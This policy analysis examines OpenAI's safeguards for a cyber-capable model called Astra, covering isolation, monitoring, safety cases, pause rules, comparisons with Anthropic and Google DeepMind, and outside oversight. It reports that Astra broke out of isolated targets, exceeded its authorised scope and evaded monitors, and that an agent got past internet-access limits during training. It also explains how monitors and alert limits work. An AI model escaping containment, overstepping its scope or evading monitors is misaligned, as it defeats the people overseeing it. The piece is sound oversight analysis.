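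Isolation needs support from the other safeguards because Astra is good at breaking it. In a test based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, Astra exploited 10 of 22 targets and Sol exploited one. OpenAI puts further barriers around such software and used the test to decide which parts to strengthen.

Monitoring is required whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it covers all tool use, including everyday use by staff. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions.

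Monitoring takes extra computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% but says varies a lot. This gives a developer under pressure a reason to monitor less, so a fixed rule is safer than deciding for each project.

The two half-hour limits, one for raising an alert and one for staff to check it, are short enough to interrupt an attack like Astra's 12-hour effort against the operating system. They may be too long if the model already has a working exploit.

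OpenAI added to these rules up to November, banning live internet access during frontier training, requiring safety cases before runs could continue, and creating a central way to stop a run. A central stop is useful when the people who receive an alert do not control the run that caused it, but someone still has to decide to use it. The internet ban is easier to apply to training than to every test, since OpenAI's experts had given Astra web access when they assessed it.

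In September, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore held back a model because of its behaviour, even though it had already released an equally dangerous class of model with safeguards.

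### What a safety case has to show

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to decisions about development as well as deployment, where development includes training a model and adding safeguards to it.

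A safety case for continuing a training run might claim that the run is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company. It would support this with narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

- The model cannot reach outside systems, because testers tried to break the isolation and failed.
- If the model did get out, a monitor would notice, because it caught nearly all the staged attempts.
- Staff would stop the run in time, because they did so in unannounced drills.

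Writing the argument down makes its weak points easier to find. The September lapse would have cast doubt on the first claim. If the second claim depended on reading the model's reasoning, Astra's results would weaken it, and OpenAI would need evidence that monitoring its actions was enough.

OpenAI accepts in the system card that Astra's cyber skill and ability to act autonomously mean the framework requires safeguards even for internal use, so a safety case for Astra could not easily reuse OpenAI's argument that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy.

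A safety case can be wrong, particularly if the people who wrote it want the run to continue. Its value depends on whether someone with the time, access and authority to reject it looks for mistakes.

### Anthropic's and Google's rules

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three policies set conditions for halting development if the developer's protections could not manage the risks. The companies' later rules on cyber capability differ more.

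Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy treated cyber operations as a capability to investigate and set no formal threshold for it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Two months later, Anthropic was still cautious enough to withhold Mythos Preview from general release, but the lack of a binding cyber rule left outsiders with less basis for holding the company accountable.

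The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a cyber threshold for models that give substantial help with high-impact attacks. The company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached such a threshold. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, but not of models that were only skilled at hacking.

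As written, OpenAI's Critical rule is the strictest of the three for a hacking model still in development. But OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, so competition could weaken its commitment, as it could Anthropic's.

### Who judges whether OpenAI complied?

OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical, which safeguards are sufficient and when paused work can resume. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. When OpenAI announced the 28 August restart, it did not name any outside body that had to approve the decision.

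Gallagher had already described this kind of self-regulation as a conflict of interest, and Johnston of the Midas Project had objected that a company can write and change its own safety plan. Astra strengthens their criticism because OpenAI reached the Critical level before it had finished rewriting the rules for it. eWeek wrote in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated.

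OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says may go beyond what the law requires. If OpenAI's legal duties cover only the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company could break the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development without breaking the law.

OpenAI delayed a valuable product, withheld another and published unflattering results, including tests in which Astra evaded its monitors. A company that only wanted to appear compliant could have left those tests out. These are good reasons to take OpenAI's account seriously, but they don't show that it judged the safeguards correctly.

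Outside assessors provide a partial check. Irregular's results show the limits of Astra's hacking skill, and AISI found behaviour that OpenAI's own alignment tests had missed. But Apollo had only three days to assess the model, and could read its reasoning on two of them. AISI did not have time to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitors during long tasks. It also did not receive the summaries of Astra's reasoning that it intended to use for monitoring in up to 80% of cases on long simulated attacks.

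These assessors tested a model that was nearly ready for release. A check on the Critical rule would have to begin earlier, with access to training runs, alerts and the safety cases for continuing runs. The news agency ANI reported in September that Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators in the company. Such evaluators could notice if staff ignored an alert or restarted a run too soon. OpenAI's leaders will still have the final say unless the evaluators can also publish their findings or stop a run.
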